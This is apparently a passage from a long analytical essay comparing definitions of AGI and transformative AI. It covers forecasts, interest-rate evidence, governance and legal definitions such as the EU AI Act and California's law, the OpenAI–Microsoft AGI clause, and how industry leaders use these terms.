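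The review also mixes up some of the targets it tries to separate. It lists TAI as a distinct concept but describes Cotra's 2050 median as a date for AGI. It also defines the 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence using Müller and Bostrom's wording, "most human professions", although the survey required machines to do every task. Language models drafted most of the text and RAND's researchers checked it, so these may be drafting errors. They don't undermine the review's main argument, but they are a reason to check the original definitions before comparing dates.

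Forecasts have mostly moved earlier, whichever target they use. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation of labour. Metaculus's forecast for AGI also moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

### What interest rates might reveal

Chow and colleagues propose looking for signs of TAI in financial markets. They consider both "aligned" TAI, which acts in line with human values and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction. They argue that investors who expected either would drive up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

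People usually save so that they can spend more later. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has less need to save and more reason to borrow now, while someone who expects to be dead by then has no use for savings. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise.

In its simplest form, the relationship is *r* = ρ + θ*g*, where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and rises if they think they may not survive. The coefficient θ measures how strongly they want to keep their spending steady over time. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

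To test this, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, along with professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. On average, when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point. Extending that relationship to 30% growth would add about 15 points to real interest rates. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which cover only ordinary changes in growth. Expected growth also explained only a small part of the changes in interest rates.

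At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was 1.6%, which by Chow and colleagues' rough calculation implied growth of about 2.6% a year over the next decade. In the Effective Altruism Forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low too. They concluded that either TAI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Interest rates alone cannot show which is true. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet visible in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

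The main reply is that TAI could lower interest rates. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract Marginal Revolution quotes in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, explain how this can happen. The gains may go mainly to households that own risky assets such as shares, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend and so save more, even though the economy is growing faster.

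Maresca's result shows that low interest rates are not proof that investors reject TAI, but it doesn't fully answer Chow and colleagues, because he defines TAI by capability and the 11% growth in his model is well below their 30% threshold. The result also depends heavily on the model. Using an earlier one, Maresca (2025) found that expectations of TAI could push interest rates up long before any breakthrough. Chow and colleagues also recognised some exceptions to their rule. For example, greater uncertainty about future growth can lower interest rates, and new goods may keep people wanting more money to spend however rich they become.

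Andrews and Farboodi examined bond prices around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025 for evidence of what investors believed. Long-term interest rates on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In the simplest model, this would mean a fall in expected growth or in the probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Under Maresca's mechanism, expected growth could have risen. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) makes the fall even harder to interpret, because it finds that interest rates fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

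Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take TAI seriously, but their definition of the term is looser than that of Chow and colleagues. They define it as AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk, and they set no threshold for growth. They also use a capability forecast to interpret the market's reaction. They count a release as good news about AI progress if Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier around that time, and as bad news if it moved later. Interest rates fell significantly only around the good news. But when Andrews and Farboodi checked other Metaculus questions about AI capabilities, even the releases they had counted as bad news appeared to be good news on average.

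## How do governance writers, funders and lawmakers use the term?

AI governance researchers have less need than forecasters to predict when transformative AI will arrive. They want to know which of AI's effects governments and companies should prepare for, and some of those effects could come from systems that fall far short of human ability. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power".

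Dafoe uses "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018, whether or not they are general. He sets a lower bar for "transformative" than Karnofsky does, using it for effects greater than the ordinary reorganisation of industries but smaller than the agricultural or industrial revolution, whose scale he reserves for "revolutionary impacts". He compares the possible changes to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution", so his definition could include a shift in military power that did not change most people's daily lives.

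Dafoe acknowledged that a broader definition might distract researchers from the most important effects. He chose it partly so that the field could contribute to wider debates about AI, and partly because very large changes can begin with something that looks minor. Few people would have seen a revolution in the first domesticated plants or the first steam engines. Even experts can misjudge their own field. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers built the first heavier-than-air plane two years later.

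The definition has no threshold for "radical", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered it less specific than definitions that refer to the industrial revolution. This vagueness would be a serious problem in a law, but it matters little in a research agenda, which only has to suggest good questions.

### Effects that don't require human-level AI

Dafoe expected some of the effects soon. According to *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the abstract of a talk he gave at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, "existing and soon-to-exist capabilities" already posed several plausible extreme challenges for governance. In slides for a workshop on machine learning and security, he sketched how such challenges could arise.

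The effect on workers depends on whether AI replaces or complements them. A translation system that produces finished documents replaces translators, while one that suggests translations for difficult terms makes each translator more productive. If most systems replaced workers, many people could lose their jobs and inequality could rise, even if no single system could do more than one job.

Markets could become concentrated because AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. If two companies each spend $1 billion on research, one with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the cost, while one with 10 million needs $100. The larger company can charge less, attract more customers and widen its lead. Dafoe thought some AI industries might become natural global monopolies for this reason, which would give governments a motive to treat AI as a strategic industry and support their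 own companies.

Surveillance and repression need only a few AI abilities. A state could combine cameras and digital records with software that profiles individuals, tailors propaganda to them and picks out likely dissidents. Autonomous weapons could reduce its dependence on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Dafoe also thought AI might strengthen democracy by improving how people make collective decisions and hold officials to account.

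Dafoe worried that AI could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country deters such an attack by keeping some weapons that an enemy cannot find, such as missiles on submarines. AI that was good only at interpreting sensor data might reveal where they are. Either side might then be tempted to strike first in a crisis, one to exploit its advantage and the other to use its weapons before losing them. Governments might also react to what they merely believe AI can do, for instance by starting a heavily funded race.

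Only one of the four sources of catastrophic risk in Dafoe's agenda explicitly involves broadly superhuman AI, namely the possibility that such systems would not share human values. The other three are lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, and competition so intense that people and institutions gradually give up what they value in order to keep up.

The value of studying these effects separately from AGI depends on how AI develops. Dafoe noted that a single advance might unlock many abilities at once, as deep learning did for image recognition, translation and game playing. A single missing input can also delay progress, as the lack of a good enough engine delayed powered flight. Dafoe wrote that if most of the important abilities arrived together, research on which would come first would be mostly unproductive. Since then, language models have improved at many tasks at once,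 but very unevenly, as GPT-5's scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains showed.

Like many forecasters, Dafoe also pairs his definition of transformative AI with forecasts of something else. He reports that experts saw about a 10% chance within a decade, and 25% within two, of AI that could transform welfare, wealth or power. But those figures come from the AI Impacts survey's question about high-level machine intelligence, a much more demanding target.

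### Four families of definition

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Matthijs Maas reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts the definitions into four families. He argues that nobody should expect to find one correct definition, because people define AI for different purposes: to build it, to study its effects or to regulate it.

| What the definition describes | Examples | Place of AGI and transformative AI |
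|---|---|---|
| The form of the system | Strong AI, foundation model, superintelligence | Most definitions of AGI |
| The path by which people would develop it | Simulating a whole brain, scaling up existing methods | Some kinds of AGI, named after the method |
| Its impact on society | General purpose technology, radically transformative AI | Transformative AI, and three definitions of AGI |
| A critical capability | High-level machine intelligence, AI that can automate science | Neither |

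Maas counts what a system can do as part of its "form", so his first family includes many definitions that are usually based on capability. He lists about twenty definitions of AGI there, most of which compare a system with people across a wide range of tasks. The fourth family is narrower and focuses on abilities that could have extreme effects in one area, such as law, science or war, whether or not the system is general.

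Maas puts OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, in the impact family. This is debatable, because a system could outperform people at such work before anyone used it. Maas puts a similar definition, that of high-level machine intelligence, which must do every task better and more cheaply than people, in the critical-capability family. A definition that mentions the economy can describe either an ability or an effect, and the wording does not always make clear which.

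Another definition of AGI in the impact family is closer to transformative AI. It requires AI to power a transformation as profound as the one that would follow if cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, so a forecaster who used it would be predicting a social change under the name of AGI. Conversely, one of Maas's six definitions of transformative AI describes it as AI that can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence", with no reference to its effect on society.

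Maas sees advantages in defining AI by its impact, because researchers can study its effects on a country without first agreeing on how engineers will build it, and can learn from historical precedents. He also warns that these precedents may mislead, since AI may differ from earlier technologies in important ways. His chapter *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* argues that examining social change helps show when a new use of AI justifies new regulation. Impact is therefore a good guide to where laws are needed, but deciding whom a law covers is a separate task.

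### Could a law use the term?

A legal definition determines who has duties and what an agency may enforce. Maas reports six requirements from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Other writers add that people should be able to tell in advance whether a model falls under the definition, ideally before anyone deploys or even develops the model.

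The table applies these requirements to transformative AI and, for comparison, to a rule that covers any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Maas does not score each term against the requirements.

| Requirement | Transformative AI | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cover too much | Doubtful if AI need only have the *potential* to transform society | Covers some large but harmless models |
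| Doesn't cover too little | Misses AI that could kill thousands without changing society | Misses small models with dangerous skills |
| Precise | No, since "radical" and "comparable" have no set limits | Yes |
| Understandable | The word suggests a smaller change than most specialists mean | Needs a technical explanation |
| Practicable | Needs difficult judgements about causes and effects | A developer can estimate it |
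| Flexible | Yes, since it doesn't depend on a technique | No, since the number goes out of date |
| Decidable in advance | Not if the effect must already have happened | Yes, usually before training starts |

Maas objects that officials may be able to apply definitions based on impact only in retrospect, after a set of models has spread through the economy. For example, if a law required a licence to release transformative AI, but AI counted as transformative only once society had changed, a company could not know whether it needed a licence until long after the release.

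The law could instead cover AI with the potential to transform society. A regulator could then decide whether a system is covered before its release, but only by forecasting its effects. If the company disagreed, a court would have to choose between competing models of the economy.

The term would also be hard to use in law because, as Maas notes, courts in many jurisdictions interpret legal terms by their widely shared ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts intend. A court might decide that an accounting program was transformative because it had changed how accountants work. Legislators could prevent this by defining the term in the law, but they would then have to settle how large the change must be, how to measure it and who decides.

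AGI would be easier to test for in advance than transformative AI, since an examiner can measure a system's abilities before release. It would still be a poor trigger for most safety laws. Its definitions differ, and Maas argues that public safety depends on a system's impact or dangerous abilities, neither of which requires full generality. A model that could design a pathogen would be dangerous even if it could do little else. He adds that people may always think "real AGI" is close but not yet here, in which case a law triggered by AGI might never apply.

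Maas nonetheless sees a reason to keep AGI in public debate. Several companies say they are trying to build it, so voters and legislators can ask whether they approve of the goal, even if they doubt the companies will succeed. A loose definition of AGI causes fewer problems in that debate than it would in a prosecution.

### When the legal stand-in goes wrong

Lawmakers often regulate a measurable proxy for what they care about. Maas calls it "governance misspecification" when the proxy diverges from the law's purpose. His examples include US export controls on computers in the 1990s. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from its adversaries, and defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second.

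Computers improved too fast for a fixed speed threshold to remain useful. If computer speed doubles every two years, ordinary machines are 32 times as fast after a decade, so a limit that once covered only exceptional machines soon covers common ones. The government had to update the threshold six times within ten years. According to Maas, the controls became less and less effective at denying adversaries the computing power they needed, and may have harmed national security by holding back the US technology industry.

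A stand-in can also miss cases the rule was meant to cover. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s bans countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without strictly putting them in orbit. The treaty's wording described the wrong thing, so updating a number would not have solved the problem.

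Both cases are warnings for AI law. Like the computer threshold, a threshold based on training computation is easy to check but may soon be out of date. A definition of AGI could leave the same kind of gap as the treaty if a developer built a dangerous system that lacked one of the required human abilities. An impact definition avoids these errors by referring directly to what people care about, but it is hard to apply in time.

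### What laws use instead

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses other categories. It classifies an AI system as "high-risk" partly by its use, for example as a safety component in a product that already needs an independent safety assessment. It also regulates general-purpose AI models, which, like AGI, can perform a wide range of tasks but don't have to match human ability. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

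California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must explain how they assess catastrophic risks. These risks include certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The California law mentions AI's effects only as risks that developers have to assess. Whether a developer has this duty depends on computation and revenue. The effects the law covers, deaths and property damage, are also far easier to count than a change in how people live.

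Neither law makes AGI or transformative AI the condition for its duties, but both have the weakness of the old export controls. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht observes that the drafters of the AI Act repeatedly targeted the technical approach of the day, which then changed. He thinks newer models would also have been hard to classify under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, if it had passed with its proposed thresholds. For example, developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and a threshold based on training computation does not count this. To keep its definitions current, California's 2025 law has a state department recommend changes to them every year.

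Maas considers two alternatives to a computation threshold. A law could cover models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. This standard would rise automatically, but an older model might escape regulation once newer ones overtook it, even though it was as dangerous as before. A law could instead list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to design a chemical weapon. An older model with a listed ability would then stay covered after newer ones overtook it. But nobody can be sure that the list includes every dangerous ability, or that tests would reveal each one.

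He concludes that definitions based on critical capabilities may be the most promising for regulation, though many still need work. This seems right for rules that must apply before release. It leaves transformative AI little role as a legal trigger, but legislators can still use the idea when deciding how much attention and money AI deserves.

### Commitments that wait for the effect

Being unable to confirm until late that AI is transformative is less of a problem for duties that aren't meant to begin early. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, Dafoe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits to benefit humanity. This duty would depend on profits measured against the size of the world economy, so nobody would have to decide whether the company's AI was general.

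As a hypothetical example, suppose a company promises to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of gross world product. If the world produces $100 trillion in a year, the promise applies only to profits above $1 trillion. A company that made a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe 20% of the $500 billion above the threshold, or $100 billion. A company below the threshold would owe nothing, so the expected cost of signing is low while such profits still seem unlikely.

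The Windfall Clause measures impact by a company's profits, which accountants can check, but profits capture only one kind of impact. AI that a state used for surveillance might transform society without earning any profit, and the benefits of a free model might spread so widely that no company gained much. A company might also move its profits to an affiliate or resist paying. Sharing the proceeds would not prevent accidents, so the clause could supplement safety rules that apply before release but could not replace them.

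Existing law already imposes some duties only after a particular effect occurs. Courts award damages after an injury, and governments tax profits after a company earns them. Legislators could likewise pass a law that raises unemployment payments if employment falls below a set level. They would need to define the fall in employment, but not the AI that might have caused it.

### Missions, funds and policy documents

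Organisations that use "transformative AI" to describe their purpose don't need a trigger. The AI company Anthropic says its mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. This wording presents transformative AI as a period that society must pass through, rather than a product that the company will finish. It also sets no level of ability or date, so an outsider would find it hard to say whether Anthropic had succeeded.

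A funder such as Coefficient Giving, with its Navigating Transformative AI fund, can support research on a 10% chance of an enormous change without deciding which systems would count as transformative. If the change never comes, the funder has wasted some money. A regulator that made the same mistake might have banned a harmless product, which is one reason laws need sharper definitions than grant programmes do.

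Government documents often use "transformative" without defining it. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes a passage from the US plan of July 2025 in which President Trump calls AI one of several "transformative technologies". He writes that breakthroughs in them could change the global balance of power, create new industries and revolutionise how people live and work. Those effects overlap with Dafoe's "welfare, wealth, or power", but the passage sets no threshold, so it may not refer to transformative AI in Dafoe's or Karnofsky's sense.

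Terms can also influence which problems policymakers notice. Maas cites research that found policymakers tend to define AI by humanlike performance, whereas AI researchers more often define it by technical function. The research suggested that policymakers' emphasis on humanlike performance might direct policy towards future threats. If so, officials could overlook a system that interprets satellite images or sets prices, because it does not resemble a person.

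### "Super intelligence" as an official term

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order, which says federal terminology should reflect the "transformative capabilities" of these technologies.

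The order defines super intelligence as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so a system does not have to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, or even general, to qualify. The legal definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter seems to fit this definition, and so would count as super intelligence under the order, because it predicts which messages are unwanted and moves them out of the inbox.

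Trump's stated objection is to the word "artificial". A week earlier, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that it makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House also argued that the new name conveys what current systems can do. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter safeguards and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

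On the day of the order, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the accord asks developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models to monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, watching for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an outside evaluator would check the safeguards, and an independent committee of each company's board would review their findings.

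These commitments belong with Maas's critical capabilities, despite the accord's title. They apply to today's most advanced models, and a company cannot postpone them by arguing that its model is not yet superintelligent. They are voluntary, and companies that fail to keep them face no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so two companies could honour it in quite different ways.

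The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and to advise whether it should modify or replace the existing definition of AI. Congress would have to pass any change to the law. If it only substituted one name for the other, existing laws would cover the same systems as before. If it limited "super intelligence" to machines that surpass people and used the term to replace "artificial intelligence" throughout federal law, rules written for ordinary AI might no longer apply to most of it.

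## Why are the two terms so often confused?

People confuse AGI with transformative AI partly because their definitions overlap. AI companies often define AGI by its economic value, and economists often define transformative AI by what it can do. Some of this overlap is defensible, but it is a mistake to treat proof of a system's ability as a forecast of how society will change, or to assume that little will change until a system has every human ability.

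### Economic value in definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a capability definition, but its focus on economically valuable work can lead readers to think about economic consequences too. Someone who pictures machines that are better than people at most paid work will probably also picture mass unemployment or an economic boom, even though the machines might be too expensive to use.

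OpenAI does not always define the term this way. In a 2026 essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, lists six definitions of AGI, two of them from OpenAI. One is the charter's, and the other, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", does not mention work or the economy.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term "AGI" a financial meaning. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) points out that such an agreement needs a more concrete test than OpenAI's charter provides, and traces what the companies and the press have since said about the clause.

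| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None published | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in December 2024 | Systems able to earn OpenAI's earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | The same rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, which an independent panel of experts would verify | OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to research methods (until 2030 at the latest) |
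| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The profit test comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors and that the news site The Information described. In the passage Willison quotes, the test requires only that systems have "the ability to generate" the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a summary of the same report, gives two conditions: the systems must outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of about $100 billion. Potential profits could satisfy the first version, but the second would require OpenAI to earn them. Writers on transformative AI disagree in the same way about whether society must already have changed.

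Profits are a poor measure of generality, as the iPhone's success shows. They are also a poor measure of transformation, for the same reasons that limit the Windfall Clause. A profit of $100 billion is only 0.1% of annual output in a $100 trillion world economy. Still, the companies had a sensible reason for the test. Both sides must be able to check whether a contract's condition has been met, and profits are easier to check than intelligence. It is a mistake to treat that condition as a definition of AGI, as The Decoder's title does, perhaps as a joke.

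The clause no longer applies. In February 2026, the companies said their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. That April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped it. The Irish Times article describes the old clause using the charter's definition and does not mention profits, so accounts differ on what AGI meant even within this one contract.

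### Ability in definitions of transformative AI

Definitions of transformative AI have also borrowed from definitions of artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI includes systems that could do the majority of 2016's jobs at roughly the cost of employing people, whether or not anyone uses them. He had good reason to include them, because people need something to look for before a transition is over. But later writers have sometimes focused on what the systems can do and overlooked the transition.

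AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, groups AGI, transformative AI, superintelligence and several other terms as attempts to define "capability milestones", or roughly the point at which AI becomes "truly intelligent". Its entry on transformative AI then gives Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is about impact. Its example of AI with that much impact is Cotra's "virtual professional", software that could handle most of the jobs people do remotely.

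The example is defensible, since Cotra did expect such a program to transform the economy. The heading is misleading because it puts every term on a single scale of ability. AISafety.info describes superintelligence as "by far the highest bar" of the terms it lists, which is true if the terms are ranked by ability. But a superintelligence that its developers never switched on would change nothing, so it would not be transformative. A surveillance system might pass Karnofsky's test without being "truly intelligent".

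In *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) change the meaning of "transformative AI" partway through. In the introduction, they prefer the term to AGI because it makes no broad assumptions about what a system must be like, and they say that AI could transform society without having all human abilities. A few pages later, they list what the transition to transformative AI requires. The first requirement is that AI "must transcend narrow domains" and learn to apply its knowledge and skills across diverse fields. The second is the ability to reason about causes, which they expect to help close the gap between specialised systems and the "general-purpose reasoning required" for transformative AI.

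López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente include generality in their list of requirements for transformative AI. A reader who accepted the list would rule out transformation through narrow AI without having considered it. Someone could reasonably predict that only general AI will transform society, but that prediction needs an argument, and the simplified example of the last few human tasks gives one.

Some writers also confuse the economist's meaning of "general" with the psychologist's. They write that transformative AI differs from the steam engine and the internet in its potential to serve as a "general-purpose technology", although the steam engine is one of economists' standard examples of one.

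The economists' conference volume on transformative AI, too, describes what the AI can do before naming it. Agrawal and colleagues open their introduction by comparing the coming change with the Industrial Revolution, turn in the next sentence to systems that "match or exceed human cognitive capabilities across virtually all domains", and only then introduce the term "transformative AI". Later they contrast the narrow systems of an earlier volume, published in 2019, with today's language models, and say that the move towards general-purpose systems calls for new research on "transformative" AI. In this account, becoming general makes AI a candidate for transforming the economy.

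That shortcut is reasonable for the volume, since the contributors had to assume a capability in order to study its effects. But it misleads readers when someone quotes a conclusion without the assumption. A finding about how machines equal to the world's brightest minds would affect wages does not necessarily apply to every kind of AI that could transform society.

In a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American organisation behind the volume, Korinek describes the economics of transformative AI as the study of how the economy may change as AI moves towards mastering all the cognitive work people can do, including tasks that don't exist yet. One of his charts shows output growing more than tenfold within 20 years if people develop "Transformative AI" in 5 to 20 years. The chart uses the same scenarios as *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper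 he wrote with Donghyun Suh, but with "Transformative AI" in place of "AGI".

Korinek also writes, without citing a statement by him, that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "expects transformative AI by 2027, if not sooner". Amodei's term is "powerful AI". According to Fortune (2025), he said that it *could* arrive by 2027 and might bring a new age of health and abundance, if it didn't kill everyone. In that account, powerful AI is the cause and the new age is a possible result. Korinek replaces the name of the cause with a term that usually refers to the result, and strengthens "could" to "expects".

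By Korinek's own definition, the change of name makes little difference, because AI that has mastered all cognitive work is close to what Amodei describes. But readers who know Karnofsky's definition would take the sentence as a forecast that AI will bring about a new industrial revolution by 2027, which is much bolder than saying that a very capable system might exist by then. In the same passage, Korinek cites Sam Altman's prediction of "superintelligence" within a few thousand days as further evidence that transformative AI may be near. The experts therefore appear to agree, although at least two of them used other terms in their predictions.

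### Naming the effect after its cause

Some people use "AGI" to mean the transformation itself, because they think AGI is its most likely cause. Toner observes that people often use the term to predict a "phase change", after which things will be quite different from how they are now. The change is the important part of that prediction, and "AGI" mainly names the moment when it begins.

The slang word "AGI-pilled" merges the two ideas. Toner defines it as thinking that AI will get very good very soon, which is a claim about ability, and that it will be "a really huge deal", which is a claim about impact. Someone who believes only one of these is not AGI-pilled by her definition. Her favourite definition of AGI, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is a joke about this vagueness and includes the phrases "the big AI thing" and "the thing everyone else is talking about".

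People often name a change after its cause. They call part of the nineteenth century the age of steam, although much of the change was in factories, railways and cities. This does little harm in hindsight, because everyone knows that the engines and their effects both arrived. It is riskier when people talk about the future, because the cause might come without the effect, or the effect might have a different cause.

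The ordinary meaning of "transformative" adds to the confusion. Governments and consultancies have long called existing AI "transformative", and talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" led newcomers to underestimate the change Karnofsky had in mind. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente write in their abstract that people widely regard AI as "a transformative force", but that its role as "a truly transformative agent" is still debated. They need "truly" to separate the specialist meaning from the everyday one.

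If a company already describes its chatbot as transformative, an employee who wants to talk about a far greater change may turn to "AGI", the best-known stronger term. AISafety.info also notes that, despite the similar names, transformative AI is unrelated to the transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use.

### Who gains from a single milestone

A company trying to build general AI has reasons to connect it with an enormous effect. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and wrote that what people will be able to do with AI "will dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity. That comparison describes a transformation, although the AGI in the mission refers to an ability. Altman acknowledges that buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small looks "weird",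 but says OpenAI does so because it believes in a future of universal prosperity. A promise to pass a set of cognitive tests would not justify such spending nearly as well.

Investors who treat the two terms as the same can use progress toward AGI to judge how close the profits are. In August 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a Spanish-language report on his and Altman's interview with TIME, warns that this is an internal estimate and that there is no universal scale to check it against. An investor could easily take it to mean that OpenAI is 80% of the way to the profits. But a system with most of the abilities its developers want can still have almost none of the expected effect if it lacks the abilities customers need.

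The AGI clause gave both companies a financial interest in the definition. Under terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI was to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The share was 20%, according to The Irish Times. If OpenAI's annual revenue had been $50 billion, for example, verifying AGI a year earlier could have saved OpenAI about $10 billion at Microsoft's expense. After the clause ended, a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company could now plan "without the fear of them triggering the AGI clause".

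Critics can also benefit from a single milestone, because it is easier to deny than a range of effects. If a system fails at something simple, a critic can show that it isn't AGI by most definitions. The system may still be able to do work that would cause large social effects, but the failure makes it tempting to dismiss predictions of those effects too.

A milestone gives journalists a story with a date. Under the headline *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (Latent Space, 2026), an AI newsletter says it usually avoids forecasts of AGI because the subject is "so ill defined and unaccountable", but it decided that missing the story would be worse and told readers to "start the clock". Reporting can also add to the confusion. Infobae concludes from Chen's estimate that OpenAI thinks a leap to "una tecnología de propósito general" ("a general purpose technology") could be months away, but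 in economics a technology takes years of adoption to become general purpose.

The Verge, reporting on a December 2024 talk by Altman, attributed to OpenAI's charter the claim that AGI would be able to "automate the great majority of intellectual labor". The charter contains no such phrase, and Willison found its definition of AGI unchanged since at least March 2019. The charter defines AGI as outperforming people, which compares a machine with a person, whereas automating their labour suggests that the machine has taken over the work, which is closer to an effect on society.

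These incentives explain only some of the confusion. The contract dispute involved money, but AISafety.info, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente merged the terms despite having little to gain. The definitions overlap enough to mislead careful people with no stake in the confusion. Incentives probably better explain why it lasts, since people who benefit from an unclear term have little reason to correct it.

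### Leaders who reject "AGI", and their substitutes

Altman has changed how he talks about AGI several times. In his December 2024 talk, he separated it from transformation, predicting that someone could build AGI and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". Economic growth would speed up, he said, but superintelligence would come long after AGI, and disruption would take longer than people expected because society has a lot of inertia. The following August, shortly after releasing GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", as Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025) reports. He later suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

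In *Our principles*, Altman uses "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in OpenAI's much shorter charter, and he uses "superintelligence" when he discusses who will hold power in the future. Yet four months later he again used AGI as a milestone, telling TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026. According to Infobae, he now associates AGI particularly with the ability to invent new things in a way that matters. That differs from the charter's standard of doing most economically valuable work, since a system might invent new materials but be bad at bookkeeping. This emphasis on invention resembles Karnofsky's description of transformative AI that develops new technologies, though Karnofsky required those technologies to change the world.

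Amodei's term "powerful AI" avoids arguments about whether a system is "general" enough. But "powerful" has no clear meaning on its own, so the term depends on the description that comes with it. His description, a "country of geniuses", covers what the systems could do, so the term does not replace "transformative AI", which is defined by AI's effects on society.

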